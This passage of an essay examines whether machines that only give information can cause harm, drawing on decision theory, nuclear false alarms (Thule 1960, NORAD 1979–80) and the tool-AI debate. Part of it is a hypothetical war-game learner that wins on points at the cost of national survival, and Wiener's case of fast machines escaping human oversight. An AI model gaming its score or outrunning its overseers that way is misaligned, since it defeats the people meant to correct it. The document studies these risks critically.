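| Perfect, but the gates are stuck | 10 | 0 |
| Always wrong, and the operator always trusts it | 28 | −18 |
| Always wrong, and the operator knows it | 2 | 8 |

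The forecaster with frequent false alarms is worth nothing because an alarm raises the chance of a flood only to about 17%. The operator should raise the gates only when the chance is above 20%, where the expected damage exceeds the cost of raising them, so she leaves them open whatever the forecast. If the gates are stuck, the perfect forecast still carries 0.47 bits, but its value falls from 8 to 0.

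That last zero is uncertain because it counts only the effects on the operator. Residents who hear the same forecast might carry their furniture upstairs, and burglars might learn which streets will be empty. Showing that an output has no value and does no harm requires considering everyone who might receive it, which is infeasible for a chatbot with millions of users.

If the operator trusts the always-wrong forecaster, she leaves the gates open before every flood, which costs $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ on average, and raises them on every dry day, which costs $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. If she learned that the machine was always wrong, she could do the opposite of what it recommended and lose only 2. The harm comes from the mismatch between the machine's accuracy and her trust in it, so the city could fix it either by repairing the machine or by telling her that it is always wrong.

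### Why outputs cannot be valued one at a time

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its cost could lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and its rivals' lowest bid anywhere from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost adds 1/96 to this, while learning the rivals' lowest bid adds 27/96. The range of the rivals' lowest bid is only twice as wide as that of the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to decide whether it wins the contract. Learning both adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains.

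The flood forecaster is a more extreme example. Suppose the city buys two of the machines that give false alarms on half of all dry days, and their errors are independent. Either machine alone is worth nothing. But when both sound an alarm, the chance of a flood rises to about 26%, and the operator should raise the gates. This rule reduces the expected loss from 10 to about 8, so the pair is worth about 2.

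Several outputs might together change a decision that none of them would change alone, which complicates the claim that an output is harmless if it changes nobody's decision. For example, a safety tester might ask a chatbot a hundred questions about a dangerous procedure and find that no single answer would change what an attacker does, even though the hundred answers together might.

### Good's theorem

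In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action. A bettor might calculate a horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and many others, and each result can be correct relative to its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in 1967 with a proof that *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs. Good showed that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change what she does for the better.

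The forecaster that gives false alarms on 10% of dry days shows why. This table splits the expected loss between tides with and without an alarm:

| Rule | Tides with an alarm | Tides without an alarm | All tides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always raise the gates | 3.6 | 16.4 | 20 |
| Always leave them open | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Follow the alarm | 3.6 | 1 | 4.6 |

An operator without the forecaster has to choose between the first two rows. With it, she can take the smaller number from each column, and the total cannot be larger than in either row. In general, if $f(a, s)$ is the probability of signal $s$ times the expected utility of act $a$ given that signal, then

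$$\sum_s \max_a f(a, s) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s f(a, s)$$

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the signal, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing before seeing it. If the same act is best after every signal, the two sides are equal and seeing the signal does not improve her choice.

Frank Ramsey proved a version of this before Good, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), which stayed unpublished for decades. Torsell found a closely related argument in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who had visited Cambridge shortly before.

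The proof needs several assumptions, most of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out:

- The information costs nothing, including time, missed opportunities and anything else the decision-maker minds.
- Getting it changes neither the relevant facts nor her options. Skyrms's counterexample is a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
- She revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and knows in advance that she will do both. Someone who expects to draw the wrong conclusion, or to choose badly once informed, has a reason not to look.
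- Her choice does not count as evidence about facts it cannot affect.
- The possible signals do not overlap, so that she always knows which one she has received.

The fourth assumption matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a psychologist has predicted whether you will take only an opaque box or also take a visible $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news would be if you learned you had chosen it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. If she offered a free look inside first, and her predictions were just as accurate for people who accepted, an evidential decision theorist would refuse. He knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, so accepting would be a sign that the opaque box was empty.

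In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue against the last assumption with a clock that has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the position only to the true one and its two neighbours. You are offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Before looking, you should take neither. But if the hand points at 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so you always lose 60 cents by looking, even though the look itself is free.

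Ahmed and Salow acknowledge a dispute over whether anyone ever gets evidence of this kind. Such evidence is a minor worry for most information-only machines, because an operator can usually tell whether her screen shows 5% or 50%. The assumption that operators revise probabilities correctly is a much bigger problem, since real operators get tired and trust machines too much.

Even when all the assumptions hold, Good's result concerns what the decision-maker expects by her own probabilities. Ahmed and Salow point out that a racing tip may still mislead the person who listens to it. The operator who trusts the always-wrong forecaster can satisfy every assumption, yet she expects to lose 2 per tide and actually loses 28. A sender who chooses which signals she sees may also steer her for his own benefit, which economists study as Bayesian persuasion. The theorem is little help to a regulator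 who wants to know whether the forecaster is safe, because he cares about the actual loss.

Good's theorem also does not cover harm that information causes without any action. The resident terrified by a forecast is harmed just by receiving it. Good's proof assumes there is no such harm, so a decision theorist who wants to include it has to subtract it separately from the value of the information.

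### When everyone hears the news

Good considers one person deciding alone, while Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considers people in a market. He agrees that "Information is of value only if it can affect action", but finds that its value to one person can differ greatly from its value to society.

In Hirshleifer's example, every member of a community has 100 units of corn now. There is a 60% chance that each will have 200 units next year and a 40% chance that each will have 80. They can trade claims on next year's corn, but cannot store any or grow more. Someone who secretly learns that the good year is coming can sell his claims on bad-year corn, which he alone knows to be worthless, and use the proceeds to buy claims on another 133 units of good-year corn. His gain comes at his neighbours' expense. If everyone learns the news at once, prices change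 immediately, nobody can profit from trading, and each person ends up with the same corn as before. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though any member would pay a great deal to be the only one who had it.

Public information can make everyone worse off. Hirshleifer showed that people who dislike risk may prefer that nobody reveal the future before they trade, and would pay an outsider who knows it to keep quiet.

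Exactly one of two riverside households will flood tonight, and each is equally likely to flood. Each owns 100, and the flooded household will lose 64. Each household's utility from owning $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, so both dislike risk. If they agree to share the loss, each ends up with 68 for certain, and a utility of $\sqrt{68} \approx 8.25$.

Now, before the households sign, a machine announces which house will flood. The household that will stay dry no longer has a reason to sign. Before the announcement, each household therefore faces an even chance of 100 or 36, with an expected utility of $(10 + 6)/2 = 8$, the same as a certain 64. The announcement costs each household the equivalent of 4, even though it is true and free and nobody misunderstands it.

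This case is consistent with Good's theorem, because the announcement removes the option to insure, which neither household has once the other knows too much. It is also consistent with the view that information matters only through its use, because the harm comes from the dry household's refusal to sign. But it refutes the more optimistic idea that accurate information can only help people who use it sensibly. A safeguard on each household's reasoning would not help, since both already reason correctly.

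The insurance still holds if the households sign before they hear the news. An early warning may also let the threatened household rescue some of its belongings, though with these numbers it would have to save a little over 6 to make up for the lost insurance. Real flood warnings often save far more than that, so the example is a poor argument against issuing them, though it does support selling insurance first.

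### Philosophical relatives

Some philosophers and scientists have connected meaning with use, which is different from saying that information matters only through its use. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that in many cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings him one. The word has meaning because speakers share a practice, so a particular utterance can mean something without affecting anybody. The words "flood expected" on a screen in an empty room still mean that a flood is expected, although their decision-theoretic value is zero because nobody is there to read them.

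Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on information theory and the brain, came closer to decision theory in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969). He described the receiver of a message as having a state of readiness, meaning what she would do in various circumstances, and explained the message's meaning by the change it selects in that state. An operator who hears one alarm from a bad forecaster may leave the gates open, but she is now ready to raise them if a second forecaster agrees. On MacKay's account, the first alarm has already changed her state. Decision theory gives that alarm value only if a second one is possible, and only because it may lead to a better choice. MacKay's account also covers changes in readiness that make nobody better or worse off.

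Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematics of Communication*, made the bolder claim that communication either affects conduct or has no detectable effect. He added that this requires a reasonably broad definition of conduct, and whether the claim holds depends mostly on how broad the definition is. The terrified resident is a counterexample if conduct includes only choices such as whether to leave the house. She fits the claim if conduct also includes a racing pulse and a sleepless night, but the claim then rules out very little.

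### The view applied to AI misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor applied a version of this view to AI in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*. They were mainly concerned with misuse, and argued that, with a few exceptions, you cannot judge whether a model is safe without knowing who will use it and in what setting.

A criminal might ask a model for a phishing email that tells an employee a project deadline is close and she should open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model is never given. Marketing departments and managers send similar emails, so a model that refused to write the phishing email would have to refuse theirs too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather defend against phishing where the attack happens, for example with programs that scan incoming mail and block known malicious links.

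They made similar arguments about biological weapons and disinformation. In their view, would-be bioterrorists could already find the information online, and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result. Most of the questions they would ask a model concern ordinary biology. On disinformation, they cited research in which misleading but true content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A model that wrote only true sentences could still help a propagandist, who would add the misleading context himself.

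The phishing argument is convincing because it is hard to tell the purpose of the request from the request alone. The biological argument depends more on facts that can change, such as how much a model adds to what people can find online, which may be different for later models than for those of early 2024. A model might also help with the laboratory steps that Narayanan and Kapoor considered hard, as they partly conceded when they wrote that AI could potentially aid that work.

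A model that decides whether to answer is in much the same position as the barrier operator. It receives a signal, the request, and has to choose under uncertainty about what the user will do. Suppose an answer brings a benefit of 1 if the user is honest and causes harm of 100 if the user is an attacker. If $q$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, the model should refuse when

$$100q > 1 - q$$

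that is, when $q$ is above about 1%. If one request in ten thousand for an urgent work email comes from a criminal, the model should write the email. If one in five requests for a way to disable the safety lock on a particular flood barrier comes from a saboteur, it should refuse. It does not know the purpose in either case, but it knows enough to treat the two differently.

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some outputs have a foreseeable use, even though nobody can be certain of it. Their own essay partly supports this objection. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, then withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. But they still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, because refusing innocent requests does much less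 harm there than it would for emails. So they accepted a safeguard inside the model in a case where the model lacks the context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining exceptions include AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they called intrinsically problematic. Here they allowed that an output can be wrong regardless of its use, whereas with the barrier lock the harm still depends on somebody using the instructions.

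Cullen (2024) replies directly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that the choice between them must be made case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that testing and training models for safety was not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over how often a request reveals its purpose.

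*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on a personal blog, defends the original view with a program that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The post argues that fears about this program are misplaced, however clever the model inside, because the engineer has limited what it can do. The post is right that the program is safe, but the reason is that so little depends on its answer, not that its output is narrow. A flood alarm also has only two possible outputs, and the city loses 18 per tide when the alarm is always wrong and always trusted.

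Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to measure marginal risk gives them a better defence. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose 99 out of 100 saboteurs whom the model refuses would find the same instructions elsewhere. Refusing a saboteur then prevents an expected harm of 1 instead of 100, so the model should refuse only if $q$ is above 50%. If one in five people asking is a saboteur, the model should now answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that people who review an account after hundreds of requests can judge its purpose much better than a model judging one request at a time. This is a reason for companies to monitor use as well as train models to refuse.

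Both points change the numbers in the calculation but not its form. If the instructions are hard to find elsewhere and many of the people who ask for them are saboteurs, the model should refuse, even though all the harm would come from the saboteurs' actions.

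## The argument from military computing that computation is already action

When a saboteur asks a chatbot how to disable a safety lock, the answer is easy to distinguish from the sabotage. The distinction is harder to draw with military computers. A machine calculates where to point an anti-aircraft gun because somebody is about to fire it, so the calculation is arguably already part of the shooting. On this view, a computer in a weapons system takes part in events itself, even if a person always pulls the trigger.

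### From gun directors to missile warning

During the Second World War, anti-aircraft crews used computing machines called gun directors. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gun that points straight at the aircraft will miss. If the aircraft is at position $p$ and keeps flying at velocity $v$, the director has to find a time $T$ such that

$$T = \tau(p + vT)$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the time a shell takes to reach the point $x$. Suppose a bomber flies at 100 metres a second and a shell would take 10 seconds to reach its present position. The gun should then point about 1,000 metres ahead of it. But if that point is further away and the shell needs 11 seconds to get there, the bomber will have flown another 100 metres. The director has to correct its answer, and then correct it again, until the corrections are too small to matter.

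This is a forecast, but its equation already includes the weapon, because $\tau$ describes the gun. The answer is useful only to people who want to hit the aircraft, whereas a flood forecast is useful to many people for many purposes. With some guns, the crew read the director's output from dials and turned the gun until its pointers matched, while with others, motors turned the gun. Matching the pointers left the crew almost nothing to decide. Even so, they could track a friendly aircraft with the director without ever firing.

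In the 1950s the US Air Force built a much larger system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). Radars sent the positions of aircraft to computers, which combined them into one picture and helped operators direct fighters towards intruders. The first sector, around New York, began operating in June 1958. The Army had objected to the project because the Air Force wanted SAGE to control the Army's anti-aircraft weapons too. In 1956 the Secretary of Defense ruled that SAGE should control all weapons for US air defence, although its commands would reach Army batteries through the Army's own system. The two services would hardly have fought over this if gun crews had been free to treat SAGE's output as information rather than orders.

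SAGE was built to defend against bombers and was no use against ballistic missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried to build the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radar stations in Greenland, Alaska and England. The system had no weapons, and its computers only warned people that missiles might be coming, so it is a better test of the argument than a gun director.

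### Smith's argument

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gave the argument its best-known form. He was a philosopher and computer scientist, and he was speaking in Budapest to a congress of physicians who opposed nuclear war. He wanted to know whether people could sleep more easily if mathematicians proved that the programs in nuclear weapons systems were correct. He thought not, for these reasons:

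1. A computer works by manipulating representations, which are symbols that stand for things such as missiles, patients or cars.
2. People formulate these representations in terms of a model, and every model is partial, because it has to ignore most of the world to be usable.
3. Action takes place in the whole world, including the parts that the model ignores.
4. People plug computers in, so computers take real actions and have real consequences.
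5. A proof of correctness relates a program to a model. It does not relate the model to the world.
6. So a computer can run a program with a proof of correctness and still do the wrong thing.

Smith illustrated the second and third steps with traffic lights that detect cars by the metal in them. Bicycles contain too little iron to fit this model, so cyclists often have trouble with these lights.

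The fifth step, which is less obvious, concerns proofs that a program is correct. Such a proof needs a specification, which describes what the program should achieve without explaining how. Suppose the specification requires two numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof contains no mistake, because $1 \times 14 = 14$, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. If he adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still meet the specification with −1 and −14. Smith concluded that such proofs only show that two formal descriptions are compatible, and proposed calling this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He thought simulations had the same limitation, because programmers build a simulated world from a model too.

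In *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, Ladkin (1996) disputed the claim that abstraction always distorts. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores their colour and taste, but the count is still exact. Ladkin also argued that people can specify a system that includes a human operator, by proving that it works if the operator does her part. These are fair criticisms of Smith's more sweeping remarks, though the point about counting doesn't apply to every abstraction. An engineer can count a barrier's gates exactly but can't model the river with the same exactness. Ladkin also accepted that a proof cannot guarantee that a program does what people intend, and agreed that the weak point is stating what the system is required to do.

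Step 4 of Smith's argument assumes that computers act, and "plug in" can mean two things there. Every computer gets plugged into the mains, and running it has some physical effects, such as drawing current and changing voltages. But Smith's examples of real actions, which are landing planes, administering drugs and controlling missiles, need a second connection, from the computer to the plane, the pump or the missile. A flood forecaster that only displays a percentage has only the first connection.

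One could therefore draw two conclusions from Smith's paper. The stronger is that all computation is action. If drawing current is enough for action, this is true but irrelevant to whether a machine is dangerous, since a computer that adds up golf scores acts in the same sense. If action requires the second connection, the claim is false of any machine without an actuator. Smith does not seem to have held this view, since he wrote that "some aspects of computation may be abstract, but action is not", which distinguishes the two.

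The weaker claim is that a computation built into a system of response has consequences, whoever takes the final action. Smith's premises support this, provided that people or devices respond to the output. Whatever the model leaves out can then affect what they do. Smith insisted that computers and people have to work properly as one system, and that certifying a single part of it is pointless.

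The weaker claim can also be tested, because it is false of a particular system if everyone would have acted the same way without the computer's output. The false alarms in the American missile warning system allow a rough check.

### The moon over Thule

Smith's main example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960 at Thule in Greenland, the first of the three radar stations to be finished. Thomas Ray describes the station in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, written for the US Air Defense Command. Its four antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, projected two flat fans of radar pulses, one above the other. A computer could calculate an object's path from its passage through the fans and predict where it would land. The system was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack.

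The station had been in limited operation for only a few days when the moon rose through the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one. The display at North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) headquarters in Colorado went to alarm level five, then the highest.

The moon is roughly 80 times as far away as the most distant missile that the radar could detect, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return, compared with about 0.03 seconds for an echo from the edge of the radar's range. If a radar matches every echo to one of its latest pulses, an echo from the moon will look like one from something much closer. This method is sensible as long as nothing farther away reflects a strong enough signal. Ray reports that the Air Force had required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but his summary doesn't mention the moon. As Smith pointed out,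 a proof that the program met its specification would probably not have revealed the omission.

Smith and Ray differ on how people recognised the mistake. In Smith's version, which relies on newspaper stories, officers conferred informally and common sense prevailed. International tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Ray says only that the computer predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. A popular version adds that the warning came with 99.9% certainty, and Wright (2015) repeats that figure in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. Ray gives the alarm level but no percentage, and his account is probably more reliable because he worked from NORAD's own records.

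It matters to Smith's argument which clue revealed the mistake. If it was the missing impact predictions, a programmer could have written a rule to ignore any alarm without them. But if it was Khrushchev's visit, the system needed people who knew about things outside the model, because no programmer would have thought of a rule about the visit in advance. Both clues may have played a part.

Either way, the computer gave its most serious warning and nobody launched anything. This is the simplest objection to the strong claim, because if the calculation had already been an act of war, the staff would have had nothing left to prevent. Thule is also poor evidence for the weaker claim, since neither Smith nor Ray records any movement of forces in response to the alarm.

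The Air Force then stopped signals from the moon from reaching the computer. Soon afterwards, test equipment and vehicles near the antennas caused false alarms. After engineers had dealt with these, satellites and their fragments caused more. Smith ended his paper by warning that "there will always be another moon-rise", and Ray's list supports this. The list also shows that engineers can improve a model one mistake at a time, as long as each mistake is survivable.

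### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Later alarms had more effect. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the alarm in a memorandum to President Carter. William Odom forwarded the memorandum to his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers intended. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars and satellites, which were working normally, had detected none. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack to be false in less than six minutes.

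Test software had passed its simulated attack to the regular display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had happened. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and Smith gave a similar account. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on these alarms, calls this a distortion.

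Before the alarm ended, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown stressed that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. But the fighters would have stayed on the ground without the computer's output, so the weaker claim is true of this system.

The alarms of June 1980 are more revealing. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), traces them almost minute by minute. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The Strategic Air Command's duty controller nevertheless sent crews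 to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then the display showed land-based missiles, and another at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines.

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending. The chip was in the equipment that assembled messages for transmission, outside the computer that analysed the sensor data.

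That detail counts against the idea that computation is special. No calculation about missiles had gone wrong, and the danger arose because the signal fed into a system set up to respond to it. A telegraph clerk who added a digit to a message might have had the same effect if the recipients had orders to respond.

The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, whether or not he believed it. His belief therefore played no part in whether the output led to action. The same would be true of a rule to raise the flood gates whenever the screen shows more than 50%.

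A conference of senior officers had a similar effect that morning. The duty officer at the Pentagon called it mainly to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. But the procedure for such conferences also required a command aircraft in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

On 6 June, NORAD's engineers reproduced the fault, and the false warnings sent crews to their aircraft again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, notes that some crews started their engines.

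| Date | Source of the false alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Staff treated it as false |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on the live display | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Bomber crews started engines, and a command aircraft took off |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip, during tests | Some bomber crews started engines |

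Afterwards, NORAD improved the machine by changing the format of the test message and installing a display of its outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command put a judgement back between the output and the act by changing its rule, so that under most conditions the duty officer would first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. They wrote that although the country depended on computers for warning, "we are not controlled by them". Someone who thinks all the danger lies in actuators can point out that everything the forces did was reversible, since crews can switch engines off and fighters can land. The designers had let a warning trigger precautions almost automatically but required people to decide on anything irreversible.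 If so, whether output and action can be separated depends on how people arrange the system, and they can arrange it well.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, was more worried. It reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This is compatible with the senators' conclusion, because a crisis can begin long before anyone launches a missile. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

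Precautions also send signals to the other side. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert, raise their own alert, and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an American official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. A crew can shut a bomber's engines down again, but that may not undo the effect on somebody who saw them start.

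Hart and Goldwater's figures show roughly how often people had to stop a warning from escalating. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went on to a more senior "threat assessment conference". None reached the last stage, a conference that would include the president, and nobody had ever called one.

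Now suppose that a surprise Soviet attack had a 1% chance of happening in any year, which is surely too high, and that the system would certainly have detected it. There were about 2.7 false threat assessment conferences a year, so the chance that any given conference concerned a real attack was roughly

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 2.7} \approx 0.4\%$$

or one in 270. A rule that launched missiles whenever officers called such a conference would almost always have launched them by mistake. Further evidence, such as silent radars, is what saved the officers from having to rely on this figure.

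The war plan had recently moved toward such a rule by adding an option to launch missiles while the United States was under attack, before Soviet warheads could destroy them. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against launching quickly on electronic warnings because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019). Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, also thought the option weakened existing safeguards. The same radar and program become more dangerous under such a plan because their output can lead to an irreversible act with less supporting evidence.

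The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the country's missiles. The officers still had to make that choice, so the strong claim fails here too. But the sensors and the program would have determined when they faced it, so machines that could not launch anything themselves would still have played a large part in any launch.

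### Wiener on speed

The value of the human step depends partly on how long it takes. In 1960 Wiener argued that a machine can escape human control just by being fast, even if it is no cleverer than its operators. Samuel replied that a machine has no will of its own, but this does not address Wiener's point about speed.

Wiener's starting point was that people control things by feedback. They act, observe the result, and correct what they are doing. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall although the brakes work perfectly. To stop a machine in time, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and do it before the damage becomes irreversible:

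$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

A faster machine reduces the right side but leaves the left side unchanged. The missile alarms show how small the margin can be. Brown's officers needed almost six minutes to conclusively dismiss the 1979 alarm, which fits within the 15 minutes of warning that the Thule radars were meant to provide but may not fit if the missile comes from a submarine. Odom once received a call with a false report of a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

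Smith similarly thought that a person who had to decide in seconds whether to destroy Europe should worry us about as much as a computer that did so, because neither could take in the whole situation. One remedy he suggested was treaties to slow the weapons down, which would increase the right side of the inequality without changing any program. This is sensible if the weaker claim is true.

Wiener also compared people who control a fast machine with patients who have locomotor ataxia. These patients have working muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. For Wiener, lacking information could be as disabling as being paralysed. The comparison bears directly on machines that only produce information, although he did not say so. A government relies partly on missile warning displays to control its forces. If a display is wrong and nobody has time to check it,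 the government can lose control of those forces even though every switch still works.

### Winning on points

Wiener expected learning machines to help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars the way a checkers program learns from real games, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first, and military technology would have changed by then. Its programmers would therefore have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning a game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

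Suppose the game awards one point for every enemy missile silo destroyed and deducts one for every silo lost. These numbers are invented:

| Policy | Enemy silos destroyed | Own silos lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at the first warning | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| Wait for confirmation | 200 | 400 | −200 |

The machine learns to launch at the first warning. The score leaves out cities and the possibility that the warning is false, in which case the launch would start the war. It also fails to measure military success properly. The game would award full points for hitting empty silos, and Odom pointed out that a quick American launch in response to an attack would hit "empty Soviet silos", since the missiles would already have left them.

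Smith's problem applies here too, because the war game is only a partial model of war. Playing more games would make the machine better at the game without showing whether the game resembled a war. The case is also like Wiener's bottle factory, except that a country might not survive long enough to correct its instructions.

The danger is greatest if the machine can launch missiles itself. But an information-only version could display the two scores to a president and leave the decision to him. Brzezinski estimated that a president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. In that time, he might well ask what each policy would achieve, but he would be much less likely to ask how the programmers had awarded the points. He would then be choosing between options that the programmers had already ranked.

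Wiener had applied this kind of reasoning to his own work in 1947, when he published a refusal to share his missile research because he expected it to become part of a system whose purpose he already knew. He cannot have thought that the research paper itself was an act of war, since a paper computes nothing and has no actuator. But such a refusal protects people only if the missile's designers cannot easily get the same results from someone else.

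## The view that a machine which only answers questions can still be dangerous

A president with five minutes to respond to a missile display can hardly question it. Most people who consult a computer have more time and are under no orders to follow its advice. If a machine can ever be safe because it only gives answers, it should be safe under these conditions.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a machine that only answers questions could be much safer than one that acts. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which hoped to build a very capable AI with safe goals. He thought the institute had neglected "tool AI", which computes and displays results for a user to use or discard, but does not act on them. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces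 his argument.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on whether she follows the route, so he saw no reason to expect it to mislead her.

He compared the instructions inside a tool with those inside an agent. Both begin by calculating which action $A$ gets the highest score $P$ on the available data $D$:

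$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(A, D)$$

An agent then carries out $A^*$, while a tool displays it along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could replace the agent's final step with the tool's in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

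Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles. In the institute's writing, an oracle was usually an agent that had its own goals but was restricted to answering questions. A tool may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but because it has no goals, it should not mislead anyone on purpose.

Critics had told him that a planner would need to gather data, which is already an action. He answered that a tool can take its data as fixed and tell the user what else would be worth collecting. Others had argued that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

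### Yudkowsky on plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He began with planning, which tools and agents both have to do. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. No program can do this for a hard problem. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are $10^{20}$ plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on how it scores outcomes.

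Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube as an example. Anyone can count the moves in a solution, but finding short solutions is hard. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing methods that no one uses unaided. A machine that planned better than people in medicine or engineering would also need to invent methods, and its users would have trouble following them.

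Those users would also have trouble checking the plans. Suppose the machine gives them a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could not verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Seeing the plan first would let them test the protein in a laboratory, which is a considerable advantage, but they would find only the effects that somebody thought to look for.

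The port city with the flood barrier shows how this can go wrong without any deception. When the gates are closed, rain and river water collect behind them, so the city can flood from the land side too. The council asks a planning tool for the cheapest way to reduce the yearly chance of a flood to below 1%. These figures are invented:

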